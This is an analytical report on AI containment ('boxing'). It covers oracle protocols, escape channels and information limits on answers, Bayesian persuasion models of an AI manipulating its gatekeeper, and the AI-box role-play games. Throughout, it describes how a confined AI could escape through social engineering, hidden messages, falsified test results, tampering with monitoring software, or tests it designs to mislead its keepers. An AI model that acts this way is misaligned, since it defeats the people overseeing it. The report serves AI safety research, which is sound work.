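The claim about observation is correct but proves little by itself. A researcher who learns only whether a simulated creature got through a maze gets one bit of information, and it is hard to see how one bit could free an AI. The rest of the argument depends on how capable the AI is and how much it knows about people. Chalmers largely accepted this. He thought escape was almost certain only for an AI far more intelligent than humans, and he expected that a simulation would give people time at first to study weaker systems. He also thought that keeping early AIs in a simulation was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies, since an embodied AI could harm people directly and compete with them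 for space and energy.

The advice to keep information from a confined AI is now hard to follow, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and the models know a lot about people before any keeper speaks to them. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still explores the idea in theory and proposes limiting the number of bits that an AI has about its environment. Restricting information can also make an AI less safe, because an AI that is supposed to learn what people value needs information about their preferences. The same information would help it manipulate them.

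### Oracles, safe questions and test chambers

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) connected Chalmers's problem with Lampson's and proposed a protocol for getting answers out of a superintelligent AI without giving it room to add messages. The keepers may ask only "safe questions", which people could have answered themselves with enough time and effort. Each question has two possible answers that seem about equally likely beforehand, so the reply needs only one bit. A group of experts can review each question before anyone asks it.

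Yampolskiy claimed only that this protocol might delay the harmful effects of superintelligence. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he again doubted that anyone could confine an AI securely in the long term, and hoped just to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracle AIs examines a less restrictive arrangement, in which people could ask the oracle questions they could not have answered themselves. A shorter companion paper by Armstrong, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls social engineering an oracle's fastest way to gain power. It also describes two dangers that don't involve releasing the oracle. People might build a brilliant technology that the oracle designed, with a harmful feature that nobody could detect. The economy might also come to depend on the oracle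 so heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off, whatever it did.

Armstrong still thought boxing was worth doing. A good box removes the physical ways out, even if it leaves the social ones. He also thought that people could agree on what makes an oracle safe much more easily than on what makes an independent AI safe. Communists and libertarians would want to give an independent AI very different values, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. (They might disagree about what to ask it, which matters a good deal if people act on the answers.)

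James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy later treated the box mainly as a place to test AI. Their first paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. Developers would want to test such a system before using it, but the tests might be dangerous if the system had reasons to tamper with them. The three thought that free conversation would be too risky once a system passed some level of ability, and that limiting it to multiple-choice answers would be safer but much less useful.

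Their second paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), explains why disconnecting the computers from the internet is not enough. An AI on a disconnected machine could still falsify its test results, interfere with the software that monitors it or alter the hardware so that part of the AI survives a reset. The paper also reports that, in the previous two years, researchers had found critical flaws in all the main products for isolating software.

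### The channels compared

*Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2016) divides escape paths into social engineering, attacks on the computer system, the use of physics that humans haven't discovered, causes outside the box, and information leaks. The table divides them further to show where a person has to act. The limits come from Lampson, Yampolskiy, Armstrong, and Babcock's group.

| Channel | Must a person act? | Proposed limit | What the limit costs |
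|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the gatekeeper | Yes, by releasing the AI or widening its access | A few fixed answers instead of free text | Explanations, designs and most open questions |
| Messages that reach outsiders | Yes, though the person may not know what the action does | Keep outputs away from untrained people | Fewer people can check or use the results |
| Advice or designs that people carry out | Yes, by following them | Ask only what people could have worked out themselves | The AI saves labour but discovers nothing beyond human reach |
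| Hidden content in outputs | Usually, because somebody has to read it or pass it on | Short, fixed formats, or random noise added to outputs | Less detail and precision |
| Faults in software or hardware | No | Several different barriers, with alarms between them | Slower computing and incompatible tools |
| Physical side effects | Sometimes, if the effect is a signal to somebody | A shielded room, and no control over moving parts | Expensive premises and awkward maintenance |
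| Outside events and sympathisers | Yes for a sympathiser or spy, no for an accident | Screening, and a site that is hard to reach | A smaller choice of staff, and slow access |

Of the escape channels, only technical faults clearly need no human help, but people can also undo the protection against those faults. Babcock and colleagues worry, for example, that developers who see a series of apparent false alarms may ignore or disable the system that produces them.

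An AI could use several channels together. It might hide content in a harmless-looking result that the gatekeeper passes to an outside expert, and the content might lead the expert to do something the gatekeeper would have forbidden. The expert may not realize the action matters. Babcock and colleagues give the example of plugging something in, which looks trivial to someone who doesn't know why the machine was disconnected.

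The remaining row covers people the AI may never have contacted. An employee might release it because they believe it deserves freedom or the world needs it. A laboratory with a working AGI would also attract spies, who could free the AI without any persuasion by copying it onto another organisation's computers.

### What twenty answers can carry

Armstrong's strictest oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". One answer allows 3 messages, two allow 3 × 3 = 9, and twenty allow 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Twenty answers therefore carry only about 32 bits, roughly the space a text file uses for four letters.

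A page of text can carry far more information than a choice among three answers. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, so a 500-word page of around 3,000 characters holds about 3,000 bits. An oracle limited to three possible answers per question would have to answer around 1,900 questions to convey as much, which would take about three months at twenty questions a day.

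| Permitted output | Different messages | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Twenty such answers | 3.5 billion | 32 bits |
| Twenty probabilities, each to three digits | 10^60 | 200 bits |
| One page of English | About 10^900 | 3,000 bits |

The third row shows that slightly relaxing the restriction on answers lets out much more information. A probability given to three digits, such as 0.274, has a thousand possible values and carries about 10 bits, about as much as six three-way answers. Armstrong notes that the keepers would need fewer follow-up questions, which might partly offset the extra information in each answer.

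These figures are upper limits on what an AI could say for its own purposes. If the keepers can check an answer and the AI wants to avoid suspicion, it has to answer correctly. It can put its own messages only into answers that nobody can check or that it is willing to get wrong. The AI also needs a reader who can understand the message. Lampson's program could send 32 bits to an owner who had the codebook, but a gatekeeper has no codebook and will see only a series of yeses and noes.

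Restricting an AI to narrow answers, such as "no" or "undetermined", slows manipulation a great deal. Flattery, moving stories and subtle arguments all take many words, and so does building a long friendship with a gatekeeper.

Limiting an AI to narrow answers can't prevent harm from the content of those answers. Suppose chemists have a list of a billion candidate drugs and ask the AI yes-or-no questions that each cut the list in half. After thirty questions they have one left, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. The answers can be very useful, but if the AI chose them with some other aim, it has also chosen which drug the chemists will develop, perhaps one whose dangers no trial would reveal. It only had to persuade the chemists that its answers were correct, and didn't need to smuggle out a message.

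Even a one-bit answer can do great harm. If a government asks an oracle AI whether a new kind of reactor is safe and builds fifty because it answers yes, the harm from a wrong answer depends on the reactors, however short the answer was. Every useful answer gives the AI some influence, because an answer is useful only if it changes someone's decision. A limit on bits reduces the number of decisions the AI can affect, but its keepers determine how important those decisions are by choosing what to ask.

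Checking answers helps with some of this. Armstrong suggests that the keepers ask questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, and check a random selection of the answers. The AI must not be able to tell in advance which answers they will check. He thinks a thousand checked answers would give a good estimate of how trustworthy the AI is, however many questions people asked.

Checking random answers works well against an AI that lies often. If 1% of its answers were false, a thousand checks would almost certainly find a lie. But if an AI told one important lie in ten thousand answers, a thousand checks would miss it 90% of the time. The method also doesn't help with questions that people can't solve.

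Armstrong also suggests resetting the oracle after every run, so that it can't pursue a plan over many conversations. This is close to Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Resetting would also prevent the AI from building up knowledge of a particular gatekeeper. But people would have to explain everything again each time, and they couldn't ask the AI to continue a long piece of work unless they handed back its earlier notes, which would restore some of its memory.

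### How much safety researchers would pay for

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how burdensome they are. Light containment, such as firewalls and ordinary virtual machines, is simple and convenient. Medium containment is modestly more burdensome, for example because it uses specialised hardware or prevents the AI from collecting information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence. It might mean allowing the AI only a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order, or putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

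Most earlier work had concentrated on heavy containment because it assumed that the AI would be superintelligent and could use any theoretically possible weakness. But the three researchers doubted that developers would accept such handicaps. A group that adopted heavy containment during a race would fall behind, and a group that didn't expect to produce AGI would see no reason to use it. So the developers who most needed strong containment might never have it. Vinge had similarly objected to building strict rules into a machine's mind, because he expected competition to favour machines without them.

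A container can also fail because people find it too annoying. Babcock and colleagues describe the risk that researchers will use a container until it gets in their way, then break something essential to get around it. A weaker container that people keep using might therefore be safer than a stronger one that they bypass.

This is a good argument for medium containment during tests. It is less persuasive for an AI that could exploit any weakness, because such an AI needs the same amount of protection however expensive that protection is. A laboratory that can't afford enough containment for a system can also choose not to run it.

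Turchin (2021) also treats confinement as an additional measure and calls it a low-quality solution by itself. His model borrows from nuclear power plants, which use several levels of defence so that no single failure causes a disaster. Three barriers that each had a 10% chance of failing would all fail only once in a thousand cases if their failures were independent, but barriers around an AI are unlikely to be independent. If the same director can authorise the removal of all three, the AI defeats all three by persuading that director.

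### What the undecidability proof shows

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containment is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this for every program and input.

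Their proof supposes that somebody has a perfect harm checker, a procedure that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running it would harm people. It then shows that such a checker could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and an input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I.
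4. Give the new program to the checker. Its verdict reveals whether T stops.

Since this would work for every T and I, it would contradict Turing's result, so no perfect harm checker can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

The proof is sound, but little follows from it about any particular system. It doesn't depend on intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can identify every harmful phone app, and people use phones despite that limit. A given program may still be open to analysis even though no method works for all programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless.

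An example from the same paper has since shown that people can solve particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most marks before stopping of any machine its size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that about 40 machines with five working states were still unresolved in 2016. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

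Much also depends on the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there is not. The requirement to let it act makes this definition demanding. Keepers could instead run only programs they had proved safe. They would reject many harmless programs, but they would never run a harmful one if their proofs and assumptions were right. Burying the computer in concrete would also contain the AI, without anyone having to predict what it would do.

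Alfonseca and colleagues expect the reply about restricted programs. They agree that engineers can prove some programs correct, including ones that schedule trains, but think that a superintelligence dealing with epidemics or poverty would be too general, and its input too complicated, for those methods. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about how hard the proofs would be and doesn't follow from the theorem. A version of the same trade-off between usefulness and safety remains, since the systems easiest to verify are probably not the ones people would most want to use.

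### The few people who need contact

Containment has one considerable advantage over ordinary computer security. Only a very small number of people need to deal directly with a boxed AGI, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, as Babcock and colleagues point out. A large company has to worry about every employee who might open a malicious email.

If each of a company's 5,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling for some trick, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fall for it would be over 99%. For a laboratory with five gatekeepers and the same individual risk, it would be about 0.5%. The AI would have to raise each gatekeeper's risk to about 63% to make the laboratory as exposed as the company.

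A capable AI might design a trick for one particular gatekeeper, whereas a company's employees mostly face crude tricks that criminals send to thousands of people at once. The high stakes would also put gatekeepers under stress, which makes mistakes more likely. And the small number of gatekeepers includes only people with authorised contact. It leaves out the technician who repairs the cooling system and the outside chemist who receives the AI's designs. A laboratory can keep the technician away from the screen, but it has to share some designs with outsiders if it wants them used.

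Companies that offer agents to the public have given up this advantage because nobody screens the millions of people who use them. A laboratory testing a new system before release could still have it, but would need to know which people resist manipulation well and what to teach them. Babcock and colleagues could cite only informal evidence from role-playing games like Yudkowsky's, and they noted in 2017 that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to the players' strategies.

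## What mathematical models say about persuading a gatekeeper

Economists have long studied how far a speaker with an obvious motive can persuade a listener who knows about it. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational listener, with no grief, vanity or tiredness to exploit. The models therefore show what danger would remain if a gatekeeper had no human weaknesses. Most of the models are about prosecutors, lobbyists and think tanks, and applying them to a gatekeeper is this report's illustration, not a result from the papers.

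Suppose the gatekeeper thinks the AI is safe with probability m and will release it only if that probability reaches a higher threshold, t. The threshold depends on how the harm of releasing an unsafe AI compares with the good of releasing a safe one. If the harm is nine times as large, the gatekeeper should wait until they are 90% sure the AI is safe. The AI wants to get out whether or not it is safe, and the gatekeeper knows this. The gatekeeper also follows Bayes's rule, giving each piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves.

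### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. Such a message can't raise the gatekeeper's estimate from m to t. If it could, a safe AI would send it, but so would an unsafe one, since it wants release just as much. The gatekeeper would therefore learn nothing from it, and the estimate would stay at m.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, reach this result for a think tank that wants a lawmaker to pass a single reform. Neither side can do better with talk than with silence. They also show that, for a speaker of this kind, one message can achieve whatever many rounds of conversation could. The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue is therefore right when the gatekeeper is perfectly rational and the decision is yes-or-no.

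Talk can work, however, when the listener has several things to grant. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, one of two reforms is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker won't pass a reform without being at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank values the second reform twice as much as the first. It can credibly recommend the first, because doing so goes against its preference. It recommends the second whenever that one is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. A recommendation of the second reform therefore leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure it is good, and the lawmaker passes it half the times it is recommended. Overall, a reform passes two times in three, while neither would pass without the think tank's advice.

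An AI that asked for either a network connection or a robot arm might gain in the same way. But the example works only because the lawmaker knows one of the options is good. A gatekeeper who thinks both requests may be dangerous has much less reason to listen.

*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) describes five conditions under which a speaker can persuade a rational listener. The message may be easier to send for speakers with good news, the two sides may share interests, or the listener may be able to check the evidence. The speaker may also care about its reputation, or be able to commit in advance to how it will report. A misaligned AI shares few interests with its keepers. An AI might build a reputation by answering truthfully for years, but an unsafe AI waiting for its chance would do the same.

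Evidence that the gatekeeper can check is more promising. If every safe AI could supply a proof that no unsafe AI could forge, the gatekeeper could conclude that an AI that didn't supply one was unsafe. The gatekeeper would then release the AI with probability m and would never release an unsafe one.

### A test that the AI designs

The AI can do better than m if it designs the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a speaker who chooses how to gather evidence but must report the result honestly. In its example, a judge initially thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if the evidence raises that probability to at least 0.5. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and still convicts 60% of the time, although only 30%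 of defendants are guilty.

The same calculation applies to the gatekeeper. If 300 of 1,000 AIs that look alike from outside are safe, then m = 0.3. The AI proposes a test that every safe AI passes and that some unsafe ones pass too. If t = 0.5, up to 300 of the 700 unsafe AIs can pass, because half of the 600 that pass will still be safe. If t = 0.9, only about 33 unsafe AIs can pass.

No test can give the AI a chance of release above m/t. The probability that the AI is both safe and released is at most m, and at least a fraction t of released AIs must be safe, so t times the chance of release can't exceed m.

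| Threshold t, with m = 0.3 | Greatest chance of release | Chance that an unsafe AI passes | Unsafe share of released AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 30.3% | 0.4% | 1% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker can gain at least as much by choosing which facts to obtain, and reporting them truthfully, as by any other form of communication with the same rational listener. So letting the AI design its own tests is a greater risk to a perfectly rational gatekeeper than the AI's eloquence. Linch counts this method as a form of AI persuasion, alongside lying and emotional pressure.

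The gatekeeper gains nothing from such a test. With t = 0.5, refusing every AI is the right decision 70% of the time. Following the test is also right 70% of the time, but all of its mistakes are releases of unsafe AIs.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) shows that a person can gain something by asking a misaligned AI about several related facts. In the paper's model, the AI knows a string of ones and zeros. The person wants to guess each digit correctly, while the AI wants the person to guess "one" as often as possible. When the AI uses its best strategy, the person's score rises by at most half the gap between their unaided score and a perfect score. If the digits are independent, the person gains nothing. A single question about whether to release an AI is like a string with one digit, so the person would gain nothing there either.

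### Tampering, hidden tests and second checks

A real AI might be able to misreport the result of its test. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a speaker that can sometimes replace a report with a message of its choice. The listener knows how often this happens but can't tell which reports are genuine.

In the gatekeeper's case with t = 0.5, an AI that could falsify up to 43% of results would still have a 60% chance of release, because it could make the official test stricter to compensate. If it could falsify any more, a pass would no longer persuade the gatekeeper, and the chance of release would drop to zero. With t = 0.9, this drop happens once the AI can falsify more than 4.8% of results. An AI may therefore have good reason to want tests it can't tamper with. But the drop protects only a gatekeeper who knows how often tampering succeeds. A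 gatekeeper who underestimates it will release too many unsafe AIs.

The AI might also run tests in private and show only the ones it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a speaker who does this can still do as well as one who must report everything, as long as it can't forge results. The speaker must also always be able to run at least one test, and the listener must have some response, such as refusal, that the speaker never prefers to the ones it hopes for.

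Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that being able to run extra tests in secret can hurt a speaker, because the listener suspects that it left something out. But this happens only if the speaker could sometimes gain by adding a selected result to the best public test. In the yes-or-no case the speaker never could, because an AI that fails the best test is certainly unsafe, and one that passes is already free.

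A gatekeeper could add a check of their own. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information would help the judge, because an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly undecided. But the check helps much less if the AI knows about it beforehand. Suppose t = 0.5 and the gatekeeper's check catches half of all unsafe AIs. The AI can then propose a weaker test that 600 of the 700 unsafe AIs pass. The check catches 300 of them, so the gatekeeper releases 600 AIs as before, and half of those are still unsafe. The check helps only if it catches more than 57% of unsafe AIs or the AI doesn't expect it.

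### Gatekeepers who make mistakes

None of these limits holds for a gatekeeper who reasons badly. Tadepalli (2022) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?* whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that the AI might get the judge to do something other than update by Bayes's rule. Eric Neyman added that the harder problem is getting an AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes.

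The ideal gatekeeper has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, which even a careful person has not done. A real gatekeeper may hear a valid argument they had never considered and be right to change their mind, or may hear an invalid one and fail to find the mistake.

An AI would still need to know how its particular gatekeeper misjudges evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) draws on work by Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang on people who make such errors systematically, and concludes that no single assumption about how people change their beliefs gives the best strategy in every situation. A strategy that works on someone who overreacts to news may fail on someone who barely reacts to it.

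Stricter standards can also backfire. In *Memory Manipulation* (2026), a speaker can either disclose its evidence or influence which past signals the listener remembers. A very demanding listener acts only on an extreme belief, which comes from remembering many favourable signals. Disclosed evidence has a limited effect on belief, but the advantage of manipulation keeps growing as the threshold for acting rises, so eventually even a speaker with excellent evidence does better by manipulating. A higher threshold always reduces wrong releases by a rational gatekeeper, but with a forgetful gatekeeper it may push a safe AI to behave just like an unsafe one. Keeping written records of earlier conversations would presumably help.

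### One gatekeeper or many

Suppose such weaknesses give each person who deals with the AI a 2% chance of yielding to it, independently of the others. If 50 people deal with it and any one of them can release it, the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If two named people must both agree to release it, the chance that both yield is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

To have an even chance of release, the AI would need a 1.4% chance of persuading each person if any one of 50 people could release it, but a 71% chance with each if two people both had to agree. Screening staff lowers the chance of persuading each person, and experiments on persuasion may help to estimate it, but the number of people who must agree can matter more than either.

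The figure of 0.04% is correct only if the two people yield independently, and they may be quite similar. They probably have the same training and employer, and may have the same hopes for what the AI could do. If an argument that has worked on the first person has a 50% chance of working on the second, the chance that both yield is 1%, which is 25 times higher. If whatever works on one always works on the other, the chance is 2%, the same as for one person alone, so the second person adds no protection.

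Two rational gatekeepers who start with the same estimate, use the same threshold and read the same test report will always reach the same decision. With a starting estimate of m = 0.3 and a threshold of t = 0.5, the AI's greatest chance of release stays at 60% however many such gatekeepers must approve it. Adding a gatekeeper with a threshold of 0.9 would reduce it to 33%. A second gatekeeper is therefore most useful if they are harder to satisfy or have separate evidence that the AI did not design.

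### Just say no

The gatekeeper's simplest strategy is to refuse no matter what the AI writes. If the gatekeeper keeps to it, the chance of release is zero, but people lose whatever good a safe AI would have done after release or with wider access.

How much the gatekeeper loses by always refusing depends on who designs the tests. If t is again 0.9, each correct release counts as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of 9. Using the AI's own best test on 1,000 AIs, the gatekeeper releases 300 safe ones and about 33 unsafe ones. The gains and losses cancel out, so always refusing would be just as good. But if the keepers had a perfect test of their own, they could gain the full 300, and always refusing would forfeit all of it.

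A better rule may be to refuse unless the evidence is conclusive. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener who could commit to this rule would force the speaker to reveal everything, since nothing less would work. But the rule is hard to keep, because a gatekeeper who is actually willing to agree when 90% sure that the AI is safe will no longer think it sensible to refuse when 95% sure. An AI that expects the gatekeeper to give in has no reason to offer better evidence.

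A penalty for breaking the rule can make it believable. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) gives the example of a politician who publicly promises to end a tax break before meeting the industry's lobbyists. Breaking the promise would damage the politician's credibility, so the lobbyists have to commission a more informative study.

A fixed penalty improves the evidence but doesn't make the person who bears it better off. Suppose a gatekeeper accepts a penalty that raises their threshold from 50% to 90%. They will make the right decision about 97% of the time instead of 70%, but the penalties they incur when they release an AI will cancel out the benefit. A laboratory could avoid this problem by imposing the penalty on an employee, since it would get the better decisions without bearing the penalty itself. The published version of the paper, *Resisting persuasion* (2021),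 shows that a penalty of uncertain size can help even the person who bears it. The best such penalty makes the speaker offer a perfectly informative test.

A gatekeeper doesn't always gain by committing to a rule in advance. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) summarises work by Jacob Glazer, Ariel Rubinstein and Itai Sher on speakers who already hold checkable evidence and choose what to show. In those models, under certain conditions, a listener who can commit to a rule does no better than one who judges each case well. A fixed rule is therefore most valuable when the AI can influence what evidence exists.

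A rule about release also doesn't prevent escape through channels that don't look like a release, such as moving files for the AI. The mathematics assumes that a committed gatekeeper stays committed, but Yudkowsky's two speakers disagree about whether that is true.

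## Games and prison cases in which a person is the one confined

Evidence about whether a person who has decided to refuse will keep refusing comes from Yudkowsky's role-playing game, in which a person plays the boxed AI, and from prisons, where the confinement is real. Neither the player nor the prisoner is much more intelligent than everyone outside. If such people sometimes talk their way out, a more capable AI presumably could too under the same conditions. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that an AI would fail, because a better persuader might have succeeded.

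### The rules of the AI-box game

One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but can otherwise resist in any way, including using bad logic, flatly refusing or dropping out of character. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

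Other rules stop the gatekeeper from ending the argument by demanding something the players can't act out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gatekeeper who wants a cure for cancer first. The AI player can announce that it has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that a week has passed. The AI player also supplies the result of every test, even an inspection of the AI's source code, on the assumption that a very advanced AI could falsify what its keepers see. The gatekeeper can accept the cure and still refuse to release the AI.

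Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after he had played twice. Before those games, the players had agreed only on the secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the AI player's restrictions both times.

### The games people have reported

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers let him out. According to Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, but still could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get the same result.

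That post also describes three later games for much more money. People had started offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. His full record is three releases in five games. He has said only that there was no "super-clever special trick" to his method and that he did it the hard way.

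The one gatekeeper who released him in the expensive games later said they had intended to be indifferent to the money because they wanted to see his methods. They also doubted that he could beat anyone who had a real motive from outside the game to win.

The best-known later player is a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. That September, Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The title is a little misleading, because Tuxedage won one game as the gatekeeper, and only the other, against a player called SoundLogic, ended with the AI's release. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage's stated record was three wins and three losses, which fits a count of only the games played as the AI.

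Tuxedage had changed the rules by then. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper can type "k" after every message or read Facebook during the game. Tuxedage banned both as contrary to the spirit of the game, which removed two of the gatekeeper's easiest defences. Tuxedage still thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that releases were the exception.

SoundLogic's comments afterwards may be the most useful result of any of these games. Other readers asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the release. SoundLogic was unsure at first and expected to know better in a week or so, but after more thought said no. SoundLogic described the conviction as a phase that the other player had induced, and one that had lasted too long to be called a momentary lapse. A real gatekeeper would come out of such a phase too late, because opening the box takes only a moment and may be irreversible.

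In 2024 a software engineer lost to a housemate called Ra. As Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), tells it, losing to somebody of roughly equal ability had seemed unimaginable beforehand. The two sat in separate rooms and played for no money. They went on for about four hours, although by Datawitch's own summary of the rules a gatekeeper who holds out for two has already won. Ra's first success, then, was to get more time. (Yudkowsky's rules allow this, if the AI player can persuade the gatekeeper to keep talking.)

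AI players also fail. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game of two hours and 20 minutes against a gatekeeper who behaved like a government office. The gatekeeper answered proposals by saying that the law forbade testing them or that a colleague had to be consulted, and everything took three times as long as the AI player had planned. The gatekeeper won and found the game uninteresting.

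Within the story, though, the gatekeeper's victory was a catastrophe. The AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and the gatekeeper had let it release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere after some engineers had checked them. None of this counted as a loss, because the gatekeeper had never agreed to let the AI out. The game can therefore understate the danger as well as exaggerate it, since a gatekeeper who firmly refuses to let the AI out may still give it everything else.

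### What so few games can show

Three releases in five games is a rate of 60%, but five games are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The results are compatible with a true chance of release anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. If the chance were 15%, three or more releases would still occur in about one five-game series out of 40. If it were 95%, three or fewer would occur about as often.

Playing for more money may make people harder to persuade, but these five games are weak evidence of that. Both low-stakes games ended in release, compared with one of the three high-stakes games. If the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would still end in release 30% of the time. Yudkowsky also chose when to stop, and his record would have been perfect if he had stopped after the third game.

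Adding Tuxedage's six games brings the total to six releases in eleven games, which narrows the range to about 23–83%. This calculation treats the games as alike, although their rules, stakes and gatekeepers differed. It also covers the two players best known for winning, so it can't represent AI players in general, still less the gatekeepers a laboratory would choose.

Nobody knows how many games went unreported. One reader of Datawitch's post who had won as a gatekeeper wondered whether others don't report wins that seemed predictable. Another reader then mentioned an easy win against a friend in about 2015. If gatekeepers had won 40 more unreported games, the six releases would be from 51 games, a rate of about 12%.

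The games are evidence against the claim that no words could make a determined person release an AI. At least two people who said this about themselves went on to release a human who was only playing an AI. One honest case is enough to show that such confidence can be mistaken, however many other gatekeepers win. But a laboratory can learn very little from it about how often its own staff would give in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", though he sometimes uses the word "experiment".

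### Objections to the game

Most complaints start with the secrecy. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a losing gatekeeper's log and decide that they would have seen through that argument. They might be right, but still lose to an argument made for them. Without a log, however, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or made a private deal. One of Datawitch's critics pointed out that a gatekeeper might take a bribe, or might falsely report a release to make people worry about AI.

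Players have answered some of this criticism. A third person read the log of Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic and confirmed that both had followed the rules. Datawitch said that much of the conversation with Ra was too personal to publish, and that it would have gone differently if both had expected an audience. As a compromise, the critic proposed that a trusted reader go through the logs and answer only a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. As early as 2002, the computer scientist Hal Finney suggested that others question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everybody could see how determined the gatekeeper was to refuse.

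These measures would deal with cheating, but secrecy would still prevent outsiders from seeing what worked and learning how to defend against it. A laboratory can't tell from the result alone whether to train its gatekeepers in logic, protect them from emotional pressure, or limit their shifts to an hour.

The low stakes are a harder problem, since everyone in the game knows that there is no AI and that typing the losing phrase will hurt nobody. Datawitch replies that the gatekeeper's task is also much easier than it would be in reality. The game lasts two hours instead of an eight-hour shift, the opponent isn't superintelligent, and the AI can get out only if the gatekeeper chooses to release it. Datawitch admits that these differences may not offset the low stakes. They probably don't, since a person who believed that release might kill their family would have a reason to refuse that no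 player has. Money is a poor substitute, because a player can decide not to care about it, as one gatekeeper did.

One of Datawitch's readers offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human playing the AI could get out. At those odds, the player would make money on average if their chance of winning were above one in eleven. The reader predicted that nobody would accept.

Role-play creates another difficulty, because a player might open the box for the sake of the story, or because their character would. The AI player can also create an achievement in the game, such as a cure for cancer, by typing a sentence, whereas a real AI would have to find the cure and doctors would have to test it. The AI player can therefore make a much stronger case for release than a boxed AI easily could. On the other hand, a person playing the gatekeeper can step out of the fiction at any moment,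 which a real gatekeeper could not do.

The results may also depend on who plays. Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. They suited his purpose, but overconfident people may also be unprepared. In the later games he accepted people who were merely curious. SoundLogic also wanted to know what kind of argument could possibly work, and called not knowing it a glaring gap. Someone who volunteers for two hours of this mainly to find out how it feels to lose has less reason to end the conversation early than a bored civil servant would, so a laboratory might do well to prefer someone like the civil servant.

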